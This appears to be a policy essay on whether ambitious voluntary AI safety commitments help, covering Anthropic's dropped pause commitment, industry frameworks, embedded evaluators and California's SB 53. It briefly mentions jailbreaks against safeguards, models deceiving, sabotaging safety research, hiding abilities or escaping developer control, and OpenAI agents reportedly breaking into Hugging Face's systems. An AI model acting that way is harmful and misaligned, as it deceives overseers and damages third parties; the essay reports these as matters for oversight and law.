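If the threshold is unknown and equally likely to be anywhere on the scale, each extra point of effort adds one percentage point to the chance of being protected, and the comparison again gives the original answer of 0.4. So someone who expects protection to fail below some high level can still value partial gains, unless they are also fairly sure that the level is out of reach.

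With a threshold at 80, a failure also affects how far the developer has to go on its next attempt. A developer left at 50 needs 30 more points, while one at 35 needs 45, so gains that protect nobody today may still make a later success easier. A developer that collapses to 25 needs 55.

### What the policy did inside Anthropic

The most detailed account of how Anthropic's old policy affected its work comes from Karnofsky. He helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 with METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, and joined Anthropic full time in January 2025 to work on its version. He then led the rewrite that removed the pause commitment. He therefore has a personal stake in believing that the original idea was sound and that the parts he removed did harm, which is roughly what he reports. But he also admits mistakes of his own, including overemphasising the protection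 of model weights, and volunteers doubts about the successes he describes.

The clearest success Karnofsky describes is robustness to jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. The ASL-3 standard required Anthropic to make it hard for people to use jailbreaks to get help with chemical and biological weapons. According to Karnofsky, the policy was a large part of why researchers gave priority to Constitutional Classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. Most of his account covers the work that followed the research. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into Anthropic's products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers had blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure partner companies selling access to Claude ran the same protections.

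Much of this work fell to busy people with other priorities, some of whom had their own views about what was dangerous. Karnofsky says that the policy settled the argument about whether the goal mattered and gave one senior officer the job of coordinating the work. People in the field call a public goal that works this way a forcing function. He believes that Anthropic would not have reached the same level of robustness without something very like the policy, though he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

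Several things could help some of the gains last. Anthropic published a report explaining why it believed it had met the ASL-3 standard, and Karnofsky has often heard colleagues object to proposed changes because the company would have to justify them in the next update. A developer with a report like this can still weaken its safeguards, but it has to explain why in writing. The classifiers are also now part of Anthropic's products, and the current policy commits the company to keeping the ASL-3 protections.

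Karnofsky has a mixed view of the effect on security. The ASL-3 standard led Anthropic to expand its security work, especially its efforts to limit how quickly data can leave its systems, which makes it harder to copy something as large as a model's weights. He considers these limits a reasonable bet. But he worries that the policy drew attention to the weights and led the company to neglect the many small, less glamorous improvements that protect against a wide range of attacks. He thinks that even without the limits, Anthropic would probably have met the easier reading of the standard, which did not require defences against sophisticated insiders. In terms of the example, some of the extra 20 points may have gone to the wrong things.

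Karnofsky thinks the requirements for the levels above ASL-3 did harm. People at Anthropic generally understood them to mean protecting the weights from state-backed attackers. He had thought from the start that this would be unachievable if very powerful AI arrived soon, but that companies should still begin working towards it and eventually "figure something out". When Anthropic began to plan for it, the work lacked the urgency of the ASL-3 effort, and the goal was so distant that staff saw two options. They could gamble on long shots that would probably waste resources, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement would not apply soon.

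In his account, the more serious damage was to Anthropic's judgement of its own models. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would require it to pause or slow down on its own, which would badly hurt the company and, he thought, bring little public benefit. He describes enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but outsiders have no good way to check. When Anthropic said it was getting harder to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached a research threshold, it could have been honestly describing a borderline model or responding to pressure.

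A scale of effort does not measure this kind of harm. A developer that scores 50 on the scale but misjudges which of its models are dangerous may be less safe than one that scores 35 and judges them correctly, because it will apply its better safeguards too late. The pressure also begins well before any failure, so it can harm a developer that never breaks its commitment.

Karnofsky's account is only limited evidence that failed commitments do good, because the jailbreak work came from a standard that Anthropic could meet and largely did. The parts that Anthropic abandoned are mostly the ones that he says did harm. A less ambitious policy that stopped at ASL-3 might therefore have produced the same gains without the pressure. A defender of the original policy could answer that ASL-3 also looked daunting in 2023, and that staff took it seriously because the alternative was to stop. Karnofsky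 instead thinks most of the policy's force came from everyone at the company knowing that leadership had publicly backed a goal, so that anyone who endangered it could expect resistance. He considers embarrassment, annoyed managers and poor performance reviews strong incentives even without the threat of a pause. Some of his colleagues were less sure, and he calls it an open question.

#### "Ambitious but achievable"

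Karnofsky concludes that a target works best when it is "ambitious but achievable" and the developer is unlikely to regret it. He compares this to running a five-kilometre race, where he gets a better time by trying to beat his own record than by trying to beat the world record. The targets in the old policy described what it would take to keep the risk low, whether or not anyone knew how to do it. Anthropic applied the new "ambitious but achievable" rule to the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap.

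The rule is sensible, but hard to apply in advance. Karnofsky says that the jailbreak goal "turned out" to be achievable. In 2023 he thought that some goals that looked impossible might prove possible, and that companies would object to any that were actually impossible. A developer that decides for itself what is achievable will also be tempted to call difficult goals unachievable, and its targets will then drift towards what it would have done anyway. Asking outside experts to estimate the difficulty beforehand would help a little.

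The rule also depends on partial progress being worth something. Karnofsky says he aims to reduce risk at the margin, and he rejects the view that developers must either do dramatically better than they are on track to do or face near-certain disaster. If he is right, moving from 30 to 45 on an achievable target is a real gain. But if safety requires reaching 80 and no achievable target comes near that, a developer can meet every target it sets and still protect nobody. It would then need to say publicly that its targets fall short of what safety requires. The old policy made such a shortfall harder to overlook because it started from acceptable risk.

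### Research on stretch goals

Management researchers have studied a similar choice between hard goals and seemingly impossible ones, which they call stretch goals. Companies often adopt stretch goals after hearing about a firm that set an outrageous target and met it, but firms that missed similar targets get less attention.

Sitkin, See and colleagues (2011), in *The paradox of stretch goals*, argue on theoretical grounds that stretch goals most tempt the organisations least able to withstand the risks. They argue that an organisation benefits if it has recently done well and has spare resources, because it can then absorb failed experiments and has the confidence to keep going. A struggling organisation has more reason to try a stretch goal but is less likely to survive the attempt. Sitkin, Miller and See (2017), in *The Stretch Goal Paradox*, report that stretch goals rarely succeed in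 practice.

By this test, Anthropic's position was mixed when it began to plan for ASL-4. It had just had a success with jailbreaks, but it had no time to spare, and time was the resource that mattered most. A developer that falls behind its competitors and announces an extraordinary safety goal to win back trust would be a worse candidate.

Gary, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Stretch Goals and the Distribution of Organizational Performance*, tested stretch goals with a computer simulation of a start-up airline. Players choose how many aircraft to buy, how many people to hire and what to charge, and an airline that grows faster than it can train staff soon loses its customers. The researchers ran the experiment once with managers on an executive MBA course, most of them in teams of three, and once with 59 students playing alone. They assigned some players a moderate profit goal, which about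 half of the players in earlier trials had reached, and others a stretch goal that only the top tenth had reached. The managers' goals were $60 million and $315 million over ten simulated years. The researchers compared results from the last of three rounds, leaving out ten teams of managers that had time for only two.

The stretch goals did not raise average or median profit by a statistically significant amount in either experiment. Among the 39 teams of managers analyzed, the median team made $6 million with a stretch goal and over $110 million with a moderate one, but results varied so widely that the gap could have been chance. Students with stretch goals made more on average than those with moderate goals, but that difference was not significant either. With stretch goals, the spread of profits was about twice as wide for the managers and more than four times as wide for the students.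 Only 19 percent of the managers' teams and 13 percent of the students met or nearly met the stretch goal.

The players who fell short behaved much as Karnofsky describes his colleagues behaving. Some made large, risky changes of strategy. Others lowered their aims until they were satisfied with what they already earned, and those close to bankruptcy stopped experimenting and tried to survive. Among the students, commitment to the stretch goal fell from 5.4 to 4.0 on a ten-point scale by the start of the last round, while commitment to the moderate goal rose slightly. This independent result makes Karnofsky's account of ASL-4 more believable. But the simulation calculated everyone's profits, so players could not overstate their results. An AI developer tests its own models and can also avoid missing a goal by deciding that it has not crossed a threshold, so the experiments may understate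 the harm an unreachable safety goal can do.

An ambitious target may leave people aiming higher even after they have given up on it. Gary and colleagues estimated the profit students were actually aiming for by the last round. Those with stretch goals had lowered their aims to about 47 percent below the target, but they were still aiming for $438 million, against $117 million for those with moderate goals. The estimate is partly circular, however, because the researchers calculated it from the assigned goal and past profits, using each student's stated commitment to decide how much weight to give the goal. The higher aims also did not lead to reliably higher profits.

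The experiments also differ from AI safety in that the players had one goal, profit, which somebody else set. An AI developer chooses its own safety commitments, which may make people more loyal to them, but it must meet them while also competing for customers and money. Gary and colleagues call for research on organisations with several goals, and say the extra complexity seems unlikely to make stretch goals work better.

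The wider spread could be good or bad for safety. Gary and colleagues point out that a venture capital fund may welcome stretch goals because one enormous success can pay for many failures. That reasoning applies to an AI developer looking for a new safety technique, provided others can copy whatever it finds, but not to guarding dangerous model weights, because other developers' success cannot undo a theft from one of them.

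## Effects on the standards of the industry

An ambitious commitment can also do good outside the company that makes it. A catastrophe could start with any developer's model, so a commitment that one company abandons may still have been worth making if it led a dozen others to take more care. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls this the "Race to the Top" and says it was part of the thinking behind Anthropic's founding.

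The argument that an ambitious commitment raises industry standards even if it is later broken has three premises. Rivals copy the commitment, they copy its requirements and not only its form, and the higher standard survives if the company that set it withdraws. If any of these is false, most of the benefit disappears. Modest commitments can spread too, perhaps more easily because they are less demanding, so an ambitious one deserves credit only for how much further it raises standards than a modest one would have.

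### How safety frameworks spread

Anthropic published a safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI published one three months later. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, though it committed only to draw up a plan if it saw warning signs of a dangerous capability. Later that month, at the AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies committed to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They included Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Samsung, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Each would decide what level of risk was intolerable and explain how it would stay below that level. Each also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards could keep the risk below that level.

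Eight months after Anthropic made its pause commitment, fifteen other companies had signed a similar one in Seoul. The Seoul text was looser, since each company chose its own thresholds and could change its approach if it explained the change publicly. But it went well beyond what Google DeepMind had committed to on its own a few days earlier.

Many of the frameworks appeared close to the deadline. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, reported from the Paris summit on new ones from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42. By early 2026, eleven companies besides Anthropic had frameworks, and Williams and Freund say many of them modelled theirs on Anthropic's. Lawmakers built on the same idea in the European Union's Code of Practice of July 2025, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which all call for large developers to have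 a written safety framework. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, see a global convergence and recommend that Chinese regulators require frameworks too.

Companies clearly copied the idea, but Anthropic's example was probably not the only reason. Of the companies named here, only OpenAI and Google DeepMind had followed it before the Seoul summit. The five new frameworks that Wildeford lists came out around a deadline that governments had helped to set, which suggests that the summits were a large part of the reason. Anthropic gave governments a working model to ask for, but METR was also helping to develop such policies in 2023, and another company might have gone first if Anthropic had not. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford raised a similar doubt about the 2023 White House commitments in MIT Technology Review's *AI companies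 promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024).

Amodei gives more weight to competition. He says recruits put pressure on other companies by telling them why they chose Anthropic, and that customers and the media can sometimes have a similar effect. He thinks people underestimate these pressures because they are decentralised and often implicit, and he thinks they are strongest when the company setting the example also leads the field. His evidence is his experience of recruiting thousands of candidates, and he has an obvious interest in the conclusion. Still, the mechanism is plausible, at least for practices that candidates can see from outside. They can see whether a company has published a safety framework but can't easily tell whether it would delay a profitable launch because of it, so a rival competing for recruits has more reason to publish a framework than to delay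 launches.

### What the other companies copied

Some of the Seoul signatories did not even publish a framework. Williams and Freund count twelve companies, including Anthropic, that had published one a year after the deadline. Even if all twelve signed at Seoul, at least four of the sixteen signatories had not published one by then.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) identifies Z.ai as a company without a safety framework and recommends that Mistral publish a full one. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. On safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-minus, OpenAI a C-plus, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-minus. The other five received Ds or worse. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk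 and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights, because their customers can add whatever controls they need.

The reviewers found no procedure at xAI that connects crossing a danger threshold to a decision about releasing the model, so its thresholds are in effect not binding. They could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the agreement of senior executives. They want OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override its safety advisory group. All three companies committed at Seoul to stop in extreme cases, but on this evidence none has given anyone outside its leadership clear authority to make it stop.

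Chinese developers copied even less of the original. In December 2024, seventeen companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed commitments organised by a state-backed industry alliance, and five more joined when the commitments were updated in July 2025. According to Zhang and colleagues, the signatories pledged to test models before release and throughout their use, and to fix security flaws promptly. Careful software companies already do much of this. The Future of Life Institute reports that neither Alibaba's cloud division nor DeepSeek has published a safety framework.

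Karnofsky has observed that no law came close to requiring pauses. He had hoped that company policies would lead to stronger rules, but they did not do so for pauses, the most demanding requirement. Williams and Freund answer that if Anthropic believes only collective action can solve the problem, it should campaign harder for regulation.

The part of Anthropic's commitment that spread was the practice of writing a framework, testing for dangerous capabilities and publishing some of the results. A commitment to do only that would have been modest for Anthropic in 2023 and easier for others to copy. A defender of the pause commitment can reply that the practice makes little sense without it, since the reason to test for a dangerous capability is to act differently if it is found. Sixteen companies also probably would not have signed a clause about not building a model at all if no developer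 had written one first, though signing it has so far required them to give up very little.

#### Embedded evaluators

A more recent commitment spread much faster. On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to accept embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access like an employee's. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that one of their purposes is to check that Anthropic keeps its safety commitments. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same day to match it. Within three weeks, the White House accord extended a looser version to its six signatories. It called only for "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), so the evaluator would not have to work inside the company.

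Anthropic has kept much of its commitment. In October it gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public.

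Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological section of a risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. The consulting firm Accenture, Anthropic's first partner, already runs a joint business group with the company, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and Anthropic is paying for its evaluation work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter saying evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

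OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months, looking for signs that models could work covertly against their developers. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce has six weeks to assess the company's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but says they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators have no access to the company's internal chat and can talk only to certain staff, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

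OpenAI presented these agreements as living up to the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz thinks they may well satisfy the accord. So a weaker joint commitment, signed after the ambitious one, gave OpenAI an easier standard to measure itself against. The ambitious commitment may still have had some effect, since no law required OpenAI to let four outside teams in, and OpenAI would have had less to match if Anthropic had offered only an annual audit.

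### Whether the standard survived

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed commitments to pause unilaterally. Some now make their actions conditional on what their competitors do. The reviewers described this as moving the goalposts and said it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

The order of events does not support a simple account in which Anthropic dropped its pause commitment and other companies followed, although Anthropic was the first to make such a commitment and dropped it the most publicly.

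| Date | Developer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Adds a clause allowing weaker safeguards if a competitor reaches a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Describes some measures as recommendations for the whole industry and says its own adoption may depend on others |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protections |
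| February 2026 | Anthropic | Drops the pause commitment |
| Between May 2024 and June 2026 | Meta | Weakens or removes the commitment it made at Seoul |

Anthropic was the first of the three companies to add a broad escape clause, and the other two added theirs within six months. They may have copied Anthropic, or they may have been responding to the same competition. The Carnegie Endowment primer had also publicly suggested such a clause in 2024. When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, Google DeepMind had already been calling some of its own measures recommendations to the industry for a year, so Anthropic was not first on that point. Of the other three companies, only Meta could have weakened its commitment for the first time in response to version 3.0.

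Williams and Freund worry that companies will use version 3.0 as an excuse to lower their commitments without adopting the risk reports and public goals that Anthropic introduced in exchange. The index cannot show whether they are right, because the institute stopped collecting evidence little more than three months after the change.

Escape clauses that depend on rivals' conduct also make an industry standard fragile. Suppose a developer may lower its safeguards if any rival passes a danger threshold without equivalent ones. If it has eight rivals, as each company in the index does, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of keeping strong safeguards on models past that threshold, the chance that all eight do so is 0.9⁸, or about 43 percent. The developer is therefore more likely than not to be free to lower its safeguards, even though each rival is likely to keep its own. If it does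 lower them, it may trigger the same clause at other companies, so one careless company could weaken safeguards across the industry.

Anthropic's current policy commits it to making a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they are more effective than its own and it can match them at a similar cost. Williams and Freund would like other companies to adopt this commitment. Doing so could spread good practices quickly, but somebody has to introduce the stronger safeguard first, and the cost condition excludes safeguards that are much more expensive for the company trying to catch up.

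Restrictions on military work offer a longer record of what happens when companies withdraw. In 2018, after staff protests, Google committed not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Wildeford describes how it removed that commitment in early 2025, citing competition. Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also abandoned earlier bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026, though Anthropic still limits domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. These reversals give little reason to hope that a voluntary standard will last after its early supporters leave. The comparison with pause commitments is imperfect because governments were offering contracts to companies that dropped their military bans, while nobody directly pays a developer to give up a pause commitment.

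Other parts of the safety frameworks have lasted. As legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks. Unlike the pause commitment, testing and disclosure are now partly required by law, so a company can no longer abandon them just because Anthropic has changed its mind.

### Evidence from human rights treaties

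States have long signed demanding human rights treaties and then ignored them, and researchers have studied whether signing them did any good. Their findings are relevant to companies that copied the form of a safety commitment without its substance.

*Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (Hathaway, 2002) compares countries that had ratified human rights treaties with countries that had not, allowing for other differences between them. It covers genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation in 166 countries over nearly 40 years. Violations were common among the countries that had ratified, and in several comparisons ratification was associated with a worse record than otherwise expected. Hathaway argues that, because monitoring is weak, governments get credit for joining a treaty whether or not they comply, and that this credit can relieve pressure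 for real change.

In *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui (2005) examined government repression from 1976 to 1999. They found that ratifying human rights treaties did not reliably improve a government's conduct and sometimes coincided with more repression. But governments were less repressive where citizens had more ties to international non-governmental organisations. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui call this the "paradox of empty promises", in which governments sign for show but help to establish a standard that activists can later use against them.

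Both studies face a selection problem because governments choose whether to ratify. A government criticized for torture may sign a treaty to quiet its critics, in which case its bad record led to the signature rather than the reverse. Statistical controls help only with differences that researchers can measure. The evidence that activists reduce repression by citing treaties is also indirect. Activist networks are linked to less repression, but this may be because they grow more easily under milder governments.

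The measurements may be misleading too. Christopher Fariss (2014), in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, argued that monitors had become stricter, which made governments' records look worse than they were. After he corrected for this, countries that had ratified the convention against torture tended to have better records. This weakens the claim that empty promises do harm, though it doesn't remove the problem of selection. Comparing AI safety grades from different years could mislead in the same way, because reviewers may expect more of companies as models become more dangerous.

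The selection problem affects the evidence on AI companies too, but both mechanisms can be seen there. Z.ai shared the credit for the Seoul commitments, but two years later it had not published the framework it had committed to. At OpenAI, people used a promise much as Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui would predict. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher whom the company recently fired, says that during his last week there he saw outside evaluators negotiating for small improvements in access. He says he asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already publicly committed to employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. Mowshowitz reports that Balesni and two other dismissed researchers see the November agreements as a retreat from that commitment. Outside evaluators still do not have the access that Altman promised, though OpenAI and Transluce say they intend to carry out a second,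 broader assessment early in 2027.

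## How law can turn a voluntary commitment into an enforceable one

Balesni could remind his colleagues at OpenAI of Altman's pledge, but no law let him enforce it. Law can give a voluntary commitment more force. A statute can let a developer write its own safety framework but require the developer to follow it. Consumer and securities law can penalise a company that misleads customers or investors about its commitments, and employment law can protect staff who report a breach.

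### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) calls it the first law in the United States on the safety of the most advanced AI. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) places its main duties on large developers, which it defines as companies with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a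 cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control.

The framework has to cover ten subjects, including how the developer sets its danger thresholds, what it does when a model crosses one, how it protects unreleased weights and how it handles risks from models it uses only internally. But the developer only has to describe its approach to each. The law doesn't set thresholds or require particular safeguards, so a developer can comply by following an undemanding framework.

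The main change from the voluntary system is that developers must now comply with their frameworks. A developer that skips a test in its framework now risks a lawsuit, where it used to risk embarrassment. Only California's Attorney General can sue under the law, and the penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation. The law does not explain how to count violations, so a safeguard missing for 30 days could be one violation or 30. Either way, the fine is small for the largest developers. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes.

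SB 53 allows a developer to lower its commitments. A large developer must review its framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It need not give notice beforehand, and nobody has to accept the justification. The developer in the earlier example, which quietly cuts its testing period from 30 days to 10, would have to explain the change, but perhaps only after it had released the model. By the day of release, it would also have to publish a report summarising its risk assessments, how far outsiders took part in them and what else it did to follow the framework.

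SB 53 had been in force for less than two months when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment. Even if the commitment had been part of the framework the law requires, Anthropic could have removed it by publishing the new text and its reasons, which it did anyway. The law would have made a difference only if Anthropic had kept the commitment in writing but violated it.

A separate provision prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt.

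Outsiders can rarely see whether a developer skipped a test or weakened its security, so enforcement depends heavily on staff reporting it. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager with the power to deal with it. They need only reasonable cause to believe what they report. If a dismissed employee shows that a report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

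New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, according to Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. The European Union's Code of Practice imposes similar duties, but only on companies that sign it. Williams and Freund note that the Code spells out provisions of the EU's AI Act, so the underlying obligations come from the Act and do not depend on a company's goodwill. All three let developers decide most of what a framework contains.

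### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

The first public dispute over compliance with SB 53 began five weeks after the law took effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as the first launch that the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The model passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's main cyber tests. OpenAI was unsure whether it belonged at the High level, so the company applied the cybersecurity safeguards as a precaution.

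Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI's framework also calls for safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group for which Gallagher writes, said that the High rating triggered this requirement and that OpenAI did not appear to have met it before release.

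OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the report it published with the model. It also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was relying on substitute tests.

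Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports that Mowshowitz and the researcher Steven Adler reached the same view. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's previous model had already led public benchmarks for working autonomously, so the company could not be sure that the new one fell short. OpenAI applied the safeguards when it could not rule out dangerous cyber capability, but went without them when it could not measure autonomy properly.

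The ambiguity would help OpenAI more against a charge of making false statements than against a charge of breaking its framework. If the company sincerely and reasonably believed its reading of the framework, the good-faith exemption would protect its statements that it had complied. But the exemption covers only statements, so a court deciding whether OpenAI had followed the framework would have to settle what it required on the day of release.

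No court has had to do so in Nolan's and Gallagher's accounts. The Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, and would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Gallagher, writing after 20 March, reports no action by the state. The allegation therefore remains unproven, and it is weak evidence about how well the law works. A prosecutor might have found no violation, still be investigating, or have had more urgent cases.

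A similar question came up in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that Calvin and the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, thought the agents had shown "Critical" cyber capability, the level at which OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before development continues. Calvin asked whether OpenAI disputed this, but neither he nor Johnston can sue under SB 53 to find out.

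### Misleading customers and investors

SB 53 leaves older legal remedies in place. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers about something that matters to their choices, and it has brought cases against companies that broke their own privacy policies. A developer that advertised 30 days of outside testing but allowed only 10 could face a similar case if customers had chosen its product because of the testing.

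Consumer law is less useful against a developer that makes a sincere commitment and later withdraws it, because a statement of intent is deceptive mainly if the company did not mean it at the time. Even people who took jobs at Anthropic because of the pause commitment would have trouble bringing a consumer claim, because they relied on it as employees rather than as customers.

Anthropic's stock market listing exposed it to lawsuits from public shareholders. According to Tech Trenches, its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after it published a prospectus in October. People who buy shares in such an offering can sue over a false statement or misleading omission in the offering documents if it concerns something important to investors, and they generally don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. To sue over later statements, such as an essay by Amodei, they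 would have to show that the company knew or recklessly ignored the truth, and that the falsehood cost them money. Private investors could sue for fraud before the listing, but there are now far more shareholders, and a public share price makes their losses easier to measure.

This liability can make a safety statement more believable. Tech Trenches doubts most of what Anthropic says about safety, but accepts that the training delay mentioned in the prospectus was real, because a false statement there would carry legal risk.

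But liability also gives companies a reason to be cautious about what they say. Anthropic's IPO filing devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies going public commonly list many risks, though SpaceX's list took only 38 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that "there can be no assurance that our efforts will be successful" in reducing catastrophic risks. Anthropic also says that deciding whether a model is safe enough to release is a judgement call, and it does not guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports.

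An investor who loses money because a safeguard fails will find it hard to claim that Anthropic hid the possibility. The warnings protect the company less if it already knows of a failure, because courts have found it misleading to describe something as merely possible when it has already happened. A listed developer therefore takes a legal risk if it discovers a serious breach of its safety policy and goes on telling investors that one might occur.

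thezvi thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. He reads it as saying that, apart from accepting embedded evaluators, Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does. Fear of lawsuits could explain this wording, but so could the wish to sell shares at a good price.

Securities law protects shareholders, whose interests can differ from the public's. Suppose a developer skips a test, releases a model early and makes an extra $500 million. Its shareholders have gained, and they have a claim only if the truth comes out and the share price falls. Someone harmed by the model has no claim as an investor, though Anthropic warns that people could sue it over harm caused by its models. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus,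 covering risks to everyone else. Shareholders also can't use their votes to make Anthropic keep a commitment, because a single special share gives the founders a combined 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters.

### Whether such laws punish ambition

A developer that can be sued for breaking its own framework has a reason to write one that is vague or easy to comply with. In August 2025 xAI said that it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher reports that xAI released a coding model with a score of 71.9 percent a week later, and that the company argued the limit did not apply to a model built for coding. SB 53 was not yet in force, but a prosecutor could check compliance with a numerical limit like xAI's much more easily than compliance with Google's commitment to run new evaluations after a "material increase in performance".

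The best evidence for the objection is Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, and its Responsible Scaling Policy still contained the pause commitment when the law was about to take effect. Anthropic could have made that policy its legal framework, but it published a separate document to meet its statutory duties. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards for them. Anthropic can therefore depart from its detailed policy without violating the duty to comply, because that duty covers only the vaguer framework. An auditor who checked only the framework would probably find that Anthropic had complied.

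The split also weakens protection for staff. An employee who reports a breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy is not necessarily reporting a violation of SB 53. The law would still protect the report if the breach created a specific and substantial danger, or if the company had misled people about it, but the employee would have to judge whether either condition applied before speaking up.

Even a fine worth eight minutes of revenue could affect what Anthropic writes. If recruits, customers and journalists give the company as much credit for a voluntary policy as for a binding one, it loses nothing by moving a demanding safeguard into the voluntary policy, so a small legal risk is reason enough to do it. But the same fine may be far too small to stop a company from breaking a binding commitment that has become expensive.

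Anthropic may have had other reasons for a separate document. SB 53 covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without human oversight, while the Responsible Scaling Policy at the time did not treat cyber operations as a formal category and said only that the company was assessing them. The law was not the original reason Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, because Karnofsky had begun to push for that change seven months before Newsom signed the bill.

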